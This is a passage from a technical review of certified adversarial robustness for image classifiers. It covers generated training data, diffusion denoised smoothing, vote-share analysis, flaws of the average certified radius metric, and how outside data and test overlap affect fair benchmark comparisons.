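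Going from 50,000 images to about a million is slightly more than four doublings, so at this rate a million real images would add about 22 points. Generated images added 4.7 points for LOT and 8.9 for Hu and colleagues' network. A million generated images therefore helped only as much as about 45,000 to 120,000 additional real ones would. This estimate is rough because the networks differ and the gain per doubling must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

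Prach and Lampert also trained on generated images directly. As they added data, their Lipschitz networks improved and then levelled off at a fixed network size, while a small noise-trained classifier for randomized smoothing kept improving. They estimated the classifier's radii from 1,000 noisy copies without a confidence bound, so its scores are not certified accuracies. The result still suggests that generated training images could help smoothing too.

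In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that certified accuracy rises monotonically with the number of generated images, citing Altstidl and colleagues. The cited results don't support this beyond a million images. The tutorial's wider conclusion, that generated data probably cannot scale indefinitely, is better supported. For adversarial training, Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that raising accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 74% to a plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as the current best network used.

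### Why images from the same data help

The output of a generator trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images depends only on those images, the generator's design and random numbers, so it contains no new observations. Generated examples could not help on Prach and Lampert's artificial dataset, because their theorem covers every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator first. Real unlabelled examples would help, because an ordinary classifier could label them from the last coordinate, and the labelled examples would reveal more of the rule.

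Generated images can therefore help on CIFAR-10 only because the usual robust training methods don't extract everything useful from the 50,000 training images. This could have several causes.

Longer training alone explains little of the gain from generated images. Altstidl and colleagues extended the training of the large LOT network from 200 to 600 passes. Certified accuracy went from 64.5% to 64.4% on real images alone, and from 67.5% to 69.1% with five million generated images. The generated images thus added three points at 200 passes, with no extra classifier training. Prach and Lampert likewise found that extra passes over a fixed dataset helped much less than extra data. None of these comparisons includes the computation used to train the generator and sample from it.

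A network that sees the same 50,000 images hundreds of times can overfit, learning details that don't carry over to new images. The generalization gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy, measures this. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy tended to rise more when generated images narrowed the gap more. SortNet is the clearest example. With real images only, removing dropout widened the gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and cut certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, the network did slightly better without dropout than with it, which suggests that the images reduced overfitting enough to make dropout unnecessary.

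Hu and colleagues offer nearly the opposite explanation. They argue that Lipschitz networks underfit, meaning they lack the capacity to learn even the training set well, and that they waste much of their capacity on unusual images. In their account, generated images are easier on average, so the network can use more of its capacity to form a robust boundary between typical examples. In support, they report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

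Prach and Lampert's results are evidence against a strict capacity limit. After 3,000 training passes without the usual random crops and flips, their Lipschitz networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, with certificates, but did much worse on test images. The two accounts may still apply to different networks. Easier images could help a small network with strong regularization, which can underfit, while more varied images could help the large LipNeXt networks, which showed signs of overfitting.

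A generative model's design determines how it fills the space between its training images. If it fills that space with plausible images, a classifier can learn regularities from them that it would not have found by itself. Gowal and colleagues' comparison of generators is the best test of this. For each generator, they trained the same kind of classifier on a million generated images, mixed with real images in the proportion that worked best. In the table, robust accuracy is the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier labelled correctly under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A lower FID means more realistic images.

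| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4 |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 55.4 |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2 |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7 |

The gain depended on which generator made the images. The diffusion model, DDPM, helped more than six times as much as the fitted Gaussian. Realism doesn't explain the whole ranking, since StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID than DDPM but gave a smaller gain. Gowal and colleagues attribute DDPM's advantage to better coverage, meaning that its images capture more of the variety in real ones. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, stays too close to the originals. In the feature space that Gowal and colleagues used to compare images, 90% of mixup's blends had a training image as their nearest neighbour, compared with 29% of DDPM's images.

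The Gaussian's samples are coloured blurs, so the classifier can hardly learn realistic detail from them. Their gain of about one point probably comes from discouraging overfitting. The rest of DDPM's gain needs an explanation more specific to the generator.

Part of the gain may come from the labels. In Gowal and colleagues' method, the classifier that labels the generated images is 95.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, far more accurate than any robust classifier. It can use the faint patterns that a robust classifier must ignore, and its labels pass on some of that ability. When they replaced it with one that was 74.5% accurate, robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.2%. That is still well above the 54.4% without generated images, so accurate labels help but are not the main source of the gain.

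The generator's assumptions also help to explain why a million images were enough. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that a Lipschitz network's training loss approaches its test loss as the training set grows, but gives no rate. Altstidl and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the plateau. But with generated images, the relevant test loss is measured on more images from the same generator. Once the network no longer overfits to the sample, drawing more images can't correct the generator's errors. If the generator produces too few unusual frogs, for example, ten million images will underrepresent them as much as one million do.

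## Whether the gains come from better models or better certification

DDS certifies 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network certifies 49%. The gain could come from a better certificate, which turns the same votes into larger radii, or from better networks, which produce more votes for the correct label. DDS uses Cohen and colleagues' theorem and sampling procedure unchanged, so its gain must come from the networks. It is harder to establish which network is responsible, and whether it labels more noisy images correctly or only labels noisy copies of the same image more consistently.

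### From certified accuracy to vote shares

The procedure certifies an image at radius r when σΦ⁻¹(bound) is at least r, where the bound is the lower confidence bound on the vote share. Applying Φ to both sides gives a condition on the votes alone:

certified accuracy at r = share of test images whose correct label has a lower-bounded vote share of at least Φ(r/σ).

At r = 0, the lower bound on the vote share has to exceed one half. Once the noise level, the number of copies and the failure rate are fixed, the networks affect the score only through the vote shares they produce, so two systems with the same distribution of vote shares certify the same percentage of images at every radius, whether or not they contain a diffusion model. This doesn't hold for methods that change the certificate itself, such as cascades and dual smoothing.

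The sampling didn't favour DDS either. Its ImageNet test used a tenth as many noisy copies per image as Cohen and colleagues' test. For the same vote share, fewer copies give a smaller lower bound, so the comparison slightly understates the gain.

More sampling can't replace a higher vote share, because it only brings the lower bound closer to the true share. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) raised the vote share itself by using the averaged class scores of several noise-trained networks as the base classifier. They modelled the effect for one CIFAR-10 image, starting from a single network and 1,000 noisy copies. Using 50 networks raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while classifying 50 times as many copies with the single network raised it by 28%.

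Horváth and colleagues also improved the sampling procedure, which reduced the computation needed for certification but did not raise scores. Their procedure tests one chosen radius in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies. It stops as soon as the image passes or has almost no chance of passing, and divides α among the stages to preserve the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, it used 55 times fewer copies with no loss of certified accuracy.

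The next table restates ImageNet results at σ = 0.5 in terms of votes, using the scores that Wu and colleagues list for each noise level. Each entry is the percentage of images whose correct label reaches the given vote share. Boosting is the ensemble method of Horváth and colleagues.

| System | Over 50% (r = 0) | 84.1% (r = 0.5) | 97.7% (r = 1.0) | 99.87% (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 57.0 | 46.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 |
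| Boosting | 57.0 | 52.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 |
| DDS | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, 304M | 77.6 | 72.4 | 64.6 | 53.7 |

The correct label wins a majority of votes on 20 percentage points more of the images with DDS than with Boosting. That lead shrinks to 10 points when the label needs 97.7% of the votes and disappears at 99.87%. The masked autoencoder, a single network for noisy images, produces correct majorities on almost the same percentage of images as DDS but near-unanimous correct votes on many more. Boosting used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and the other two used 10,000, which puts DDS at a disadvantage to Boosting in the last column but does not affect the comparison between DDS and the autoencoder.

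Average accuracy on noisy images can't show this difference. Suppose classifier A correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image, while classifier B correctly labels every copy for 90% of images and no copies for the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 90%. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 requires a vote share of 84.1%, so A certifies every image and B certifies 90%. A radius of 0.5 requires 97.7%, so A certifies no images and B still certifies 90%.

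### Which network raises the vote shares

Better denoising accounts for part of the gain. With the classifier unchanged, training the denoiser on the full diffusion range instead of a single noise level raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images by 12 points at σ = 0.5. This accuracy is the average share of votes for the correct label across the test images.

To study the classifier's effect, Carlini and colleagues kept the diffusion model fixed and compared two classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with and without fine-tuning on denoised training images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on the full test set, using the best noise level for each radius.

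| Classifier | Outside images | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the transformer leads the Wide-ResNet by five to seven points at every radius. Fine-tuning both classifiers cuts the transformer's lead at radius 0.5 from 7.3 points to 1.7, and at radius 1.0 the transformer goes from 6.0 points ahead to 0.9 behind. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the two fine-tuned classifiers are roughly level at the larger radii. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet matches or beats the transformer without fine-tuning at every radius, and it uses no outside images.

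Based on this result, Carlini and colleagues write that a small amount of training lets them surpass earlier smoothing results without external data. Their comparison supports this at radii 0.25 and 0.5, but not at larger radii. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet certifies 49.5% at radius 0.75, against 52.4% for Boosting, and 36.4% at radius 1.0, against 39.8% for DRT, another ensemble method.

They attribute the transformer's original lead to its greater tolerance of the changes that noising and denoising make to an image. The EDM sampler's results support this, since its sharper images cut the transformer's lead in accuracy on noisy copies at σ = 0.5 from 7.6 points to 0.1. Adapting the classifier to blurred images or giving it sharper ones therefore narrows the gap sharply, and neither requires outside data.

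The experiment doesn't show how much the outside images help, because the classifiers differ in both architecture and training data. The transformer is also larger, with 87 million parameters against 36 million, and works at a higher resolution. The benefit of pretraining could even exceed the transformer's lead, since transformers usually do worse than convolutional networks when trained on little data. Separating the two effects would require a transformer trained only on CIFAR-10, or a Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

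Hedayatnia and colleagues put a third classifier, a ResNet-110, behind the same diffusion model, and it certified 45.2% of images at radius 0.5. It scored 10.5 points below the Wide-ResNet, even though both are residual networks, and that gap is larger than the one between the Wide-ResNet and the pretrained transformer. The ResNet-110 has about a twentieth of the Wide-ResNet's parameters, but fine-tuning it with adversarial noise brought it almost level with the unmodified transformer. These scores come from only 500 images, so differences of two or three points from Carlini and colleagues' results mean little. But the choice and training of the classifier moved the score by far more than that, with the denoiser and the certificate unchanged.

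### Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy

Dividing certified accuracy by the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier can separate accuracy from consistency. The ratio is the percentage of correctly labelled images whose vote is strong enough to certify the radius. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, DDS certifies 71.1% of images with a clean accuracy of 82.8%, a ratio of 86%. The ratio is 87% for Boosting and 90% for the larger masked autoencoder. Since DDS's ratio is no higher than Boosting's, its 14-point lead over Boosting at this radius comes entirely from labelling more images correctly.

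The results change as the noise increases. In each column below, the radius is twice σ, so certification requires the same vote share, 97.7%. The entries are ratios in per cent, calculated from the scores reported by Wu and colleagues.

| System | σ = 0.25, r = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, r = 1.0 | σ = 1.0, r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 73 | 65 | 43 |
| Boosting | 87 | 78 | 64 |
| DDS | 86 | 70 | 49 |
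| Denoising masked autoencoder, 304M | 90 | 83 | 63 |

DDS starts level with Boosting but falls 15 points behind at σ = 1.0. A stricter threshold can't explain the drop, because the required vote share stays the same. The number of copies can't explain it either, because it makes little difference at this vote share. DDS still has a higher ratio than Cohen and colleagues' network at all three noise levels, although that network trained on noise.

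At radius 3, the certified accuracy of DDS is 22% of its clean accuracy. For DRT the ratio is 47% in Carlini and colleagues' comparison, but that is probably too low. The published DRT scores appear to use the best noise level in each column, so the clean accuracy of 49.8% may come from a system at σ = 0.5, which can't certify radius 3. Two ensembles that Horváth and colleagues tested at σ = 1.0 give a better comparison, because each pair of scores comes from a single system. One had a certified accuracy of 20.2% and a clean accuracy of 44.6%, a ratio of 45%. The other had 21.2% and 38.6%, a ratio of 55%.

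Sampling matters much more at this radius, because a test with 10,000 copies allows at most three votes for other classes. But the larger masked autoencoder kept 42% of its clean accuracy under the same limit as DDS, so having too few copies can't explain most of DDS's deficit.

The ratio has a serious weakness as a measure of robustness, because it can fall when a system improves. Suppose a system labels 50 images out of 100 correctly and certifies 45 of them, for a ratio of 90%. A better classifier also labels 20 harder images correctly, but by majorities too narrow to certify. The ratio drops to 64%, although no image has fewer correct votes than before. A classifier that always names the same class, by contrast, has a ratio of 100% at every radius that the number of copies allows.

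A low ratio is therefore convincing evidence of weak votes only when certified accuracy is also low. At σ = 1.0 and radius 3, DDS labels 15 percentage points more of the images correctly than the first of Horváth and colleagues' ensembles but certifies seven points fewer. Labeling extra images correctly by narrow votes can't lower the number certified, so DDS must have fewer images with near-unanimous votes, as measured with its smaller number of copies. At σ = 1.0 and radius 2, DDS and Boosting certify similar percentages of images, 29.5% and 28.6%, so the lower ratio for DDS may just reflect the additional hard images it labels correctly.

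Fine-tuning affects the ratio differently for different classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, it raised the Wide-ResNet's ratio from 66% to 74% and its clean accuracy by only two points. The transformer's ratio stayed at 72%, while its clean accuracy rose by three points. The Wide-ResNet mainly learned to label denoised copies more consistently, which the transformer already did fairly well.

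### Why the average certified radius misleads

The average certified radius summarises the curve of certified accuracy against radius as one number, the area under the curve. It equals the sum of the radii of the correctly classified test images, with every other image counted as zero, divided by the size of the test set. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten proposed a customised model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those based that claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

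They object on theoretical grounds that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach any average radius, given enough noisy copies. In an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1.0, they compare this classifier with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The table gives the average certified radius.

| Noisy copies | Always the same class | 90% correct on every image |
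|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. After the second change, the constant classifier stays ahead, because the radius certified by unanimous votes keeps growing, while a vote share of 90% can never certify a radius above 1.28.

The theorem matters less when there are more classes. On CIFAR-10, the constant classifier is right on a tenth of the images, so its average radius is 0.38 at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 noisy copies per image. Plain noise training reaches 0.534. The constant classifier would need about 10²⁴ copies per image to reach an average of 1.0.

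The practical problem is that Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as the vote share approaches 100%. The radius grows by σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) per unit of vote share, where φ is the standard normal density. That rate is 2.5σ at a vote share of one half, 37σ at 99%, and more than 1,000σ just below 100%. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the average as raising another image's from zero to 76%. Raising an image's share from 10% to 49% adds nothing. Researchers who want a high average therefore have an incentive to work on images the network already handles well.

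They found that the existing training methods favour such images. They measured the average gradient that each image contributes during training, which shows how strongly it affects the network's weights. With plain noise training, images with a vote share above one half had gradients 0.45 times as large as the others. With CAT-RS, the method with the highest average radius before theirs, the ratio was 4.28. On CIFAR-10, these specialised methods left more images with a vote share near zero than plain noise training did.

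To show how easy the score is to raise, Sun and colleagues modified plain noise training to neglect hard images. Partway through training, their program drops images whose vote share is below 40% or 50%. It then shows the remaining images more often if their estimated radii are larger, and searches for noise of the same length that makes the network fail. At σ = 1.0, the program drops 42% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at that noise level.

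| Training | Average radius | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Consistency regularization | 0.757 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Sun and colleagues' recipe | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

The recipe has the highest average radius and the lowest clean accuracy. For a user who cares about radii below 0.5, it is worse than plain noise training, although its average radius is 58% higher. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well but never learns certain difficult faces.

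The average is also easy to miscalculate. Hedayatnia and colleagues define it over the whole test set, but their printed values fit an average over correctly classified images only. For unmodified DDS on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their certified accuracies imply an average radius of about 0.50. They print 0.804, which is 0.50 divided by the clean accuracy of 62%. At σ = 0.25, the same correction lowers their best value from 0.658 to about 0.50, which is below rather than above the 0.564 of Sun and colleagues' recipe, though the recipe's score comes from ten times as many copies. The correction doesn't affect their certified accuracies at individual radii.

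Sun and colleagues propose replacing the average with the distribution of p_A, here the correct label's vote share, measured with about 100,000 copies. Anyone can then estimate the score for a different number of copies without running the network again. Suppose a device can process only 100 copies per image and the allowed failure rate is 1%. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 then requires a vote share of about 81%. In the published distribution for their recipe, 31.6% of test images reach that share, so the expected certified accuracy is about 31.6%. The conversion also works backwards, from a published curve to the distribution.

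The distribution gives a strict test of progress. One model is better than another in every certification setting if, for every vote-share threshold from 50% to 100%, at least as many of its images reach it. In many pairs of models, neither passes this test against the other. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, plain noise training was best for thresholds between 50% and about 65%, and the specialised methods were better at high thresholds. The test only compares models at the same noise level, because a vote share of 84.1% certifies a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25 and 1.0 at σ = 1.0.

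### Accuracy under noise or robust training

DDS is the best argument that robustness is mostly accuracy under noise. It beat every earlier specially trained system on ImageNet at radii 0.5 and 1.0, although neither of its networks had adversarial training, a consistency loss or any other preparation for certification. At radius 0.5 its votes were no stronger than Boosting's, so higher accuracy explains the lead. Sun and colleagues give another reason to doubt the specialised methods. On ImageNet, a simplified version of their recipe achieved 85% to 97% of the best specialised method's improvement in average radius over plain noise training.

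But in several experiments, certified accuracy rises while clean accuracy barely changes, which the accuracy view can't explain. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, Sun and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 43.6% for both plain noise training and CAT-RS. Plain training certifies 19.4% of images at radius 2 and 12.2% at radius 3, while CAT-RS certifies 26.8% and 20.2%. Both use a ResNet-50, so neither architecture nor clean accuracy accounts for the difference. The equal clean accuracy also shows that specialised training doesn't always sacrifice hard images, since the correct class wins a majority on as many images with CAT-RS as with plain training.

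The consistency loss that Wu and colleagues use also strengthens the votes. On their larger masked autoencoder at σ = 0.5, it added 2.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 5.3 at 1.0 and 7.9 at 1.5. At σ = 1.0, it added 2.0 points at radius 0.5 and 5.7 at radius 3.0. At each noise level, the gain is greater at larger radii, which require a larger vote share, as expected from a loss that penalises disagreement between noisy copies.

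Training can also strengthen the votes of a classifier that follows a diffusion model. For Hedayatnia and colleagues' ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, fine-tuning on denoised images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 12 points, but clean accuracy only from 78.4% to 79.0%. Adding adversarial noise then raised certified accuracy by almost three more points but lowered clean accuracy to 76.4%. That second gain is small for a test on 500 images, but the 12-point gain is not. Almost none of the 12-point gain came from labelling more images correctly.

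Strong votes don't require robust training, though. Horváth and colleagues obtain them by averaging networks that differ only in their random starting points. If ζ is the correlation between two networks' responses to the noise, averaging k networks multiplies the variance of the gap between two class scores by

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

which approaches ζ as k grows. When the correct class leads on average, a smaller variance means that fewer noisy copies reverse the order. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, averaging three plain noise-trained networks raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, but certified accuracy at radius 2 rose from 19.4% to 23.2%. They report that the method also works with denoised classifiers, where it increased the average certified radius by up to 17%.

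Stronger votes also don't have to reduce clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 using only the first two parts of their recipe, dropping hard images and showing easy ones more often. Clean accuracy was 68.5% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 32.4%, compared with 65.7% and 22.0% for plain noise training. At this noise level, clean accuracy fell only when they added the adversarial noise.

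Accuracy therefore explains most of DDS's lead at small radii, but at large radii consistent votes matter as much, and training can improve consistency separately. Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that DDS's weakness at large radii can be fixed. At radius 3, their unmodified classifier kept 22% of its clean accuracy, the same as in Carlini and colleagues' test. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised that to 33%, and adversarial noise raised it to 43%, about the same as the larger masked autoencoder. The test used only 100 photographs, so the percentages are rough, but the diffusion model, number of copies and certificate were the same in all three cases.

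## What counts as external data and what makes a comparison fair

In their comparison tables, Carlini and colleagues give DDS a tick under "Extra data" because its classifiers were trained on images from outside the benchmark. The tick doesn't show how many outside images there were, which part of the system was trained on them, or whether they were labeled, all of which affect what the comparison means.

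### How outside images get in

External data here means real images or labels from outside the benchmark's training set that influenced any part of the system. The definition must cover every part because researchers now build these systems from networks that other people trained on their own data.

Most outside data enters through classifier pretraining. The images may have labels, as in the ImageNet-21k pretraining of DDS's CIFAR-10 transformer, or captions, as with CLIP. They may also have neither. *BEiT* (2021), which introduced the kind of transformer that DDS uses on ImageNet, trains the model to predict hidden parts of an image. The model predicts entries from a fixed visual vocabulary instead of pixels, and a separate network, the tokenizer, converts each image into a 14-by-14 grid of these entries. BEiT uses a public tokenizer from earlier work, so the images that trained the tokenizer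 also influenced BEiT, even though the finished classifier never runs the tokenizer.

Such chains are hard to trace from the published papers. Carlini and colleagues name ImageNet-21k as the pretraining set of their CIFAR-10 transformer. For BEiT-Large, they give the size, accuracy and software library but say only that its pretraining set was larger than ImageNet, so readers have to look up the downloaded weights to learn more. Hedayatnia and colleagues don't state the pretraining data of their ImageNet classifier, BEiT-v2.

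Outside images can also go straight into the training set. Salman, Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using self-training, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), the paper that introduced SmoothAdv. The idea came from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which argues that a classifier can learn to be stable around an image without knowing the image's true label. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 labels the new images, as in Gowal and colleagues' later method. Salman, Yang and colleagues used 500,000 of these images and also tried pretraining on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

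The denoiser has so far brought in little outside data, because the diffusion models behind the main results were trained only on their own benchmark. A diffusion model trained on web images would bring in more. A perceptual training loss can also bring in outside data, because it usually compares images using features from another pretrained network. Generated images bring in outside data if the generator, or a network that labels or filters the images, was trained on it.

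| Benchmark | System | Outside images | How they entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, self-trained | 500,000 | Extra training images, labelled by a CIFAR-10 network |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, pretrained | ImageNet at 32 pixels | Classifier pretraining, with labels |
| CIFAR-10 | DDS, vision transformer | ImageNet-21k | Classifier pretraining, with labels |
| CIFAR-10 | DDS, Wide-ResNet | None | – |
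| CIFAR-10 | Denoising masked autoencoder | ImageNet-1k | Encoder pretraining, without labels |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion classifier | None | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network | 940 million | Pretraining of the filter for generated images |
| ImageNet | DDS, BEiT-Large | ImageNet-21k | Classifier pretraining, plus the tokenizer's data |
| ImageNet | Cascade | Captioned web images | Classifier initialised from CLIP |
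| ImageNet | FT-CADIS | LAION-2B and others | Classifier pretraining |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues' system | Not stated | Pretraining of BEiT-v2 |
| ImageNet | Denoising masked autoencoder | None | – |

Carlini and colleagues list two versions of SmoothAdv and mark one as using extra data, but they don't say which kind. We can work this out from the original results. All figures are certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

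| SmoothAdv version | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside data | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 |
| Self-trained on 500,000 images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
| Both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 |
| Row with a tick in Carlini and colleagues' table | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |

The ticked row also gives clean accuracies of 80.1% and 62.2% for the systems at radii 0.75 and 1.0, which only the self-trained version matches. So a tick in this column means half a million images without human labels for SmoothAdv, but roughly 14 million labelled images for DDS.

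### Where a tick or a cross misleads

Hu and colleagues' generated images are hard to classify in a yes-or-no column for external data. The generator learned only from the benchmark's training set, but the model that filtered its images was a ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network that other researchers had pretrained on 940 million images with noisy labels. Hu and colleagues fitted only its last layer to the benchmark. They describe the filter in their text but label the entry in the results table only "+DDPM", which refers to the generator.

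By the definition above, this system uses more outside images than DDS does. But filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so a tick for outside data would be as misleading as a cross, because it would exaggerate how much the data helped. Outside data can also affect other systems indirectly. *LipNeXt* trained on generated images from Hu and colleagues, and if these were the filtered ones, the 940 million photographs also contributed slightly to its results.

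RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, puts very different training sets in one category. One of its lists ranks CIFAR-100 classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. The classifier in first place trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand for every real training image, but has a cross under "Extra data", meaning no extra data. The cross is defensible if the column refers to real images and the generator saw only the CIFAR-100 training set. A method called decoupled Kullback–Leibler divergence loss appears on the list both with and without the 50 million images, and both entries have a cross. It scores 39.2% with them and 31.9% without, although the network trained without them is slightly deeper.

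A score's external-data label can also be lost when researchers copy the score from one paper to another. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, the SmoothAdv scores exactly match those of the version that used outside data, but that data isn't mentioned. This makes their own method look worse by comparison. Their description of their CIFAR-10 system mentions no outside images, and the system certified 62.8% at radius 0.5, just behind SmoothAdv. Without outside data, SmoothAdv certifies 57.6% at that radius, and the best other competitor is MACER at 59.0%. Their method would then lead by 3.8 points, and its lead at radius 0.75 would grow from 2.7 points to 5.8. They conclude from the table that methods without a denoiser do better at radii up to 0.5. With the SmoothAdv row corrected, those methods do better only at 0.25, by 1.4 points on a sample of 500 images.

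Even the original SmoothAdv paper includes one unclear comparison. For small ℓ∞ perturbations, it compares other methods with the best of all its trained networks, including those trained with outside data. The table doesn't show whether the best network used outside data, and some of the competing methods used none.

### Test images in the training data

A large pretraining set may contain some of the benchmark's test images, or close copies of them. This is a risk for both benchmarks, because ImageNet-1k comes from ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, and researchers have used both of these larger collections for extra training. Carlini and colleagues report no check for such overlap.

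Overlap doesn't invalidate any certificate. It can only make the test images unrepresentative of new ones, and there is a limit to how much this can raise a score. Let q be the share of test images with a copy in the pretraining data, and s the certified accuracy on the rest. Even if the system certified every copied image, its overall score would be

s + q(1 − s).

If s is 70% and one test image in twenty has a copy, the score rises by at most 1.5 points. A third of the test images would need copies to raise the ImageNet score at radius 0.5 from 57.0%, the best earlier result, to the 71.1% that DDS reached. That much overlap is unlikely, so copies are a poor explanation for DDS's main result, though they could easily account for a lead of one point.

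Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, looked for a subtler overlap between the huge synthetic training sets and the test set. They compared images by their features, the numbers a network computes to describe an image, and found that synthetic images resembled the test images much more closely than the original training images did. Robustness also improved most on the test images with the closest synthetic matches. Training on only a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. Pan and colleagues conclude that networks in effect train on near-duplicates of test images, and that current benchmarks may overestimate robustness.

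The similarity alone is weak evidence of an unfair advantage, because any larger sample, whether of generated images or real photographs, comes closer to any given image. If images vary in k independent directions, a sample m times as large shrinks the typical distance to the nearest match by a factor of about m^(1/k). With a thousand times as many images and 20 directions, the nearest match is about 30% closer, even if the generator never saw a test image.

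The 1% experiment is more striking, but choosing the most similar images requires looking at the test set, so the selected images carry information about it that the full synthetic set doesn't. The result does show that a few relevant images provide most of the benefit for each test image, which is also how Prach and Lampert explain the slow gains from real data. Testing on new photographs from the same source as the test set would settle whether the full synthetic set improves robustness on CIFAR-like images in general. It does if it helps as much on the new photographs as on the original ones.

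*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* reports a test of this kind on language models, measuring how much synthetic training data widens the gap between a model's benchmark score and its score on matched held-out questions. Synthetic data that resembled the benchmark could inflate scores as much as training on the test questions. Models trained on such synthetic data also did much worse on mathematics problems rewritten with a new setting but the same solution. Image classifiers may behave differently, but the result makes Pan and colleagues' concern worth testing on certified networks, many of which are trained on images from the same kinds of generator.

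### Three rules for comparing systems

The strictest rule is to compare systems only when they have learned from the same data. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a gain came from the method or from the images. The main SmoothAdv experiments likewise used the same network designs, batch size and learning-rate schedule as Cohen and colleagues, so that the comparison would be direct. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that results for a new technique on a larger network can mislead, because the extra capacity may be responsible for the gain.

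Applying this rule reverses the conclusion about DDS on ImageNet at radius 0.5. In *DiffSmooth*'s comparison, where both systems used a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, DDS's certified accuracy was 3.6 percentage points lower than that of SmoothAdv without a denoiser.

A ban on outside data would defeat the purpose of denoised smoothing, which is to certify classifiers that already exist. It could also favour methods that work well on small datasets over methods that improve with larger ones. One solution is to give every method the same outside data. Jeong and Shin did this by starting all their classifiers from the same CLIP transformer, and DDS still beat plain noise training. The drawback is that every earlier method has to be retrained whenever a better classifier appears.

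A more lenient rule would allow any disclosed data and require separate rankings for systems with and without outside data. RobustBench comes close to this with its "Extra data" column, but it keeps all systems in one ranking. Pan and colleagues also call for more transparency, along with new evaluation protocols. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers make their own comparisons. But it works only if the categories are informative, and the 940-million-image filter would fit badly in either list. More detailed categories would solve that problem but leave few systems in each. Outsiders also can't check a disclosure about a private collection of images.

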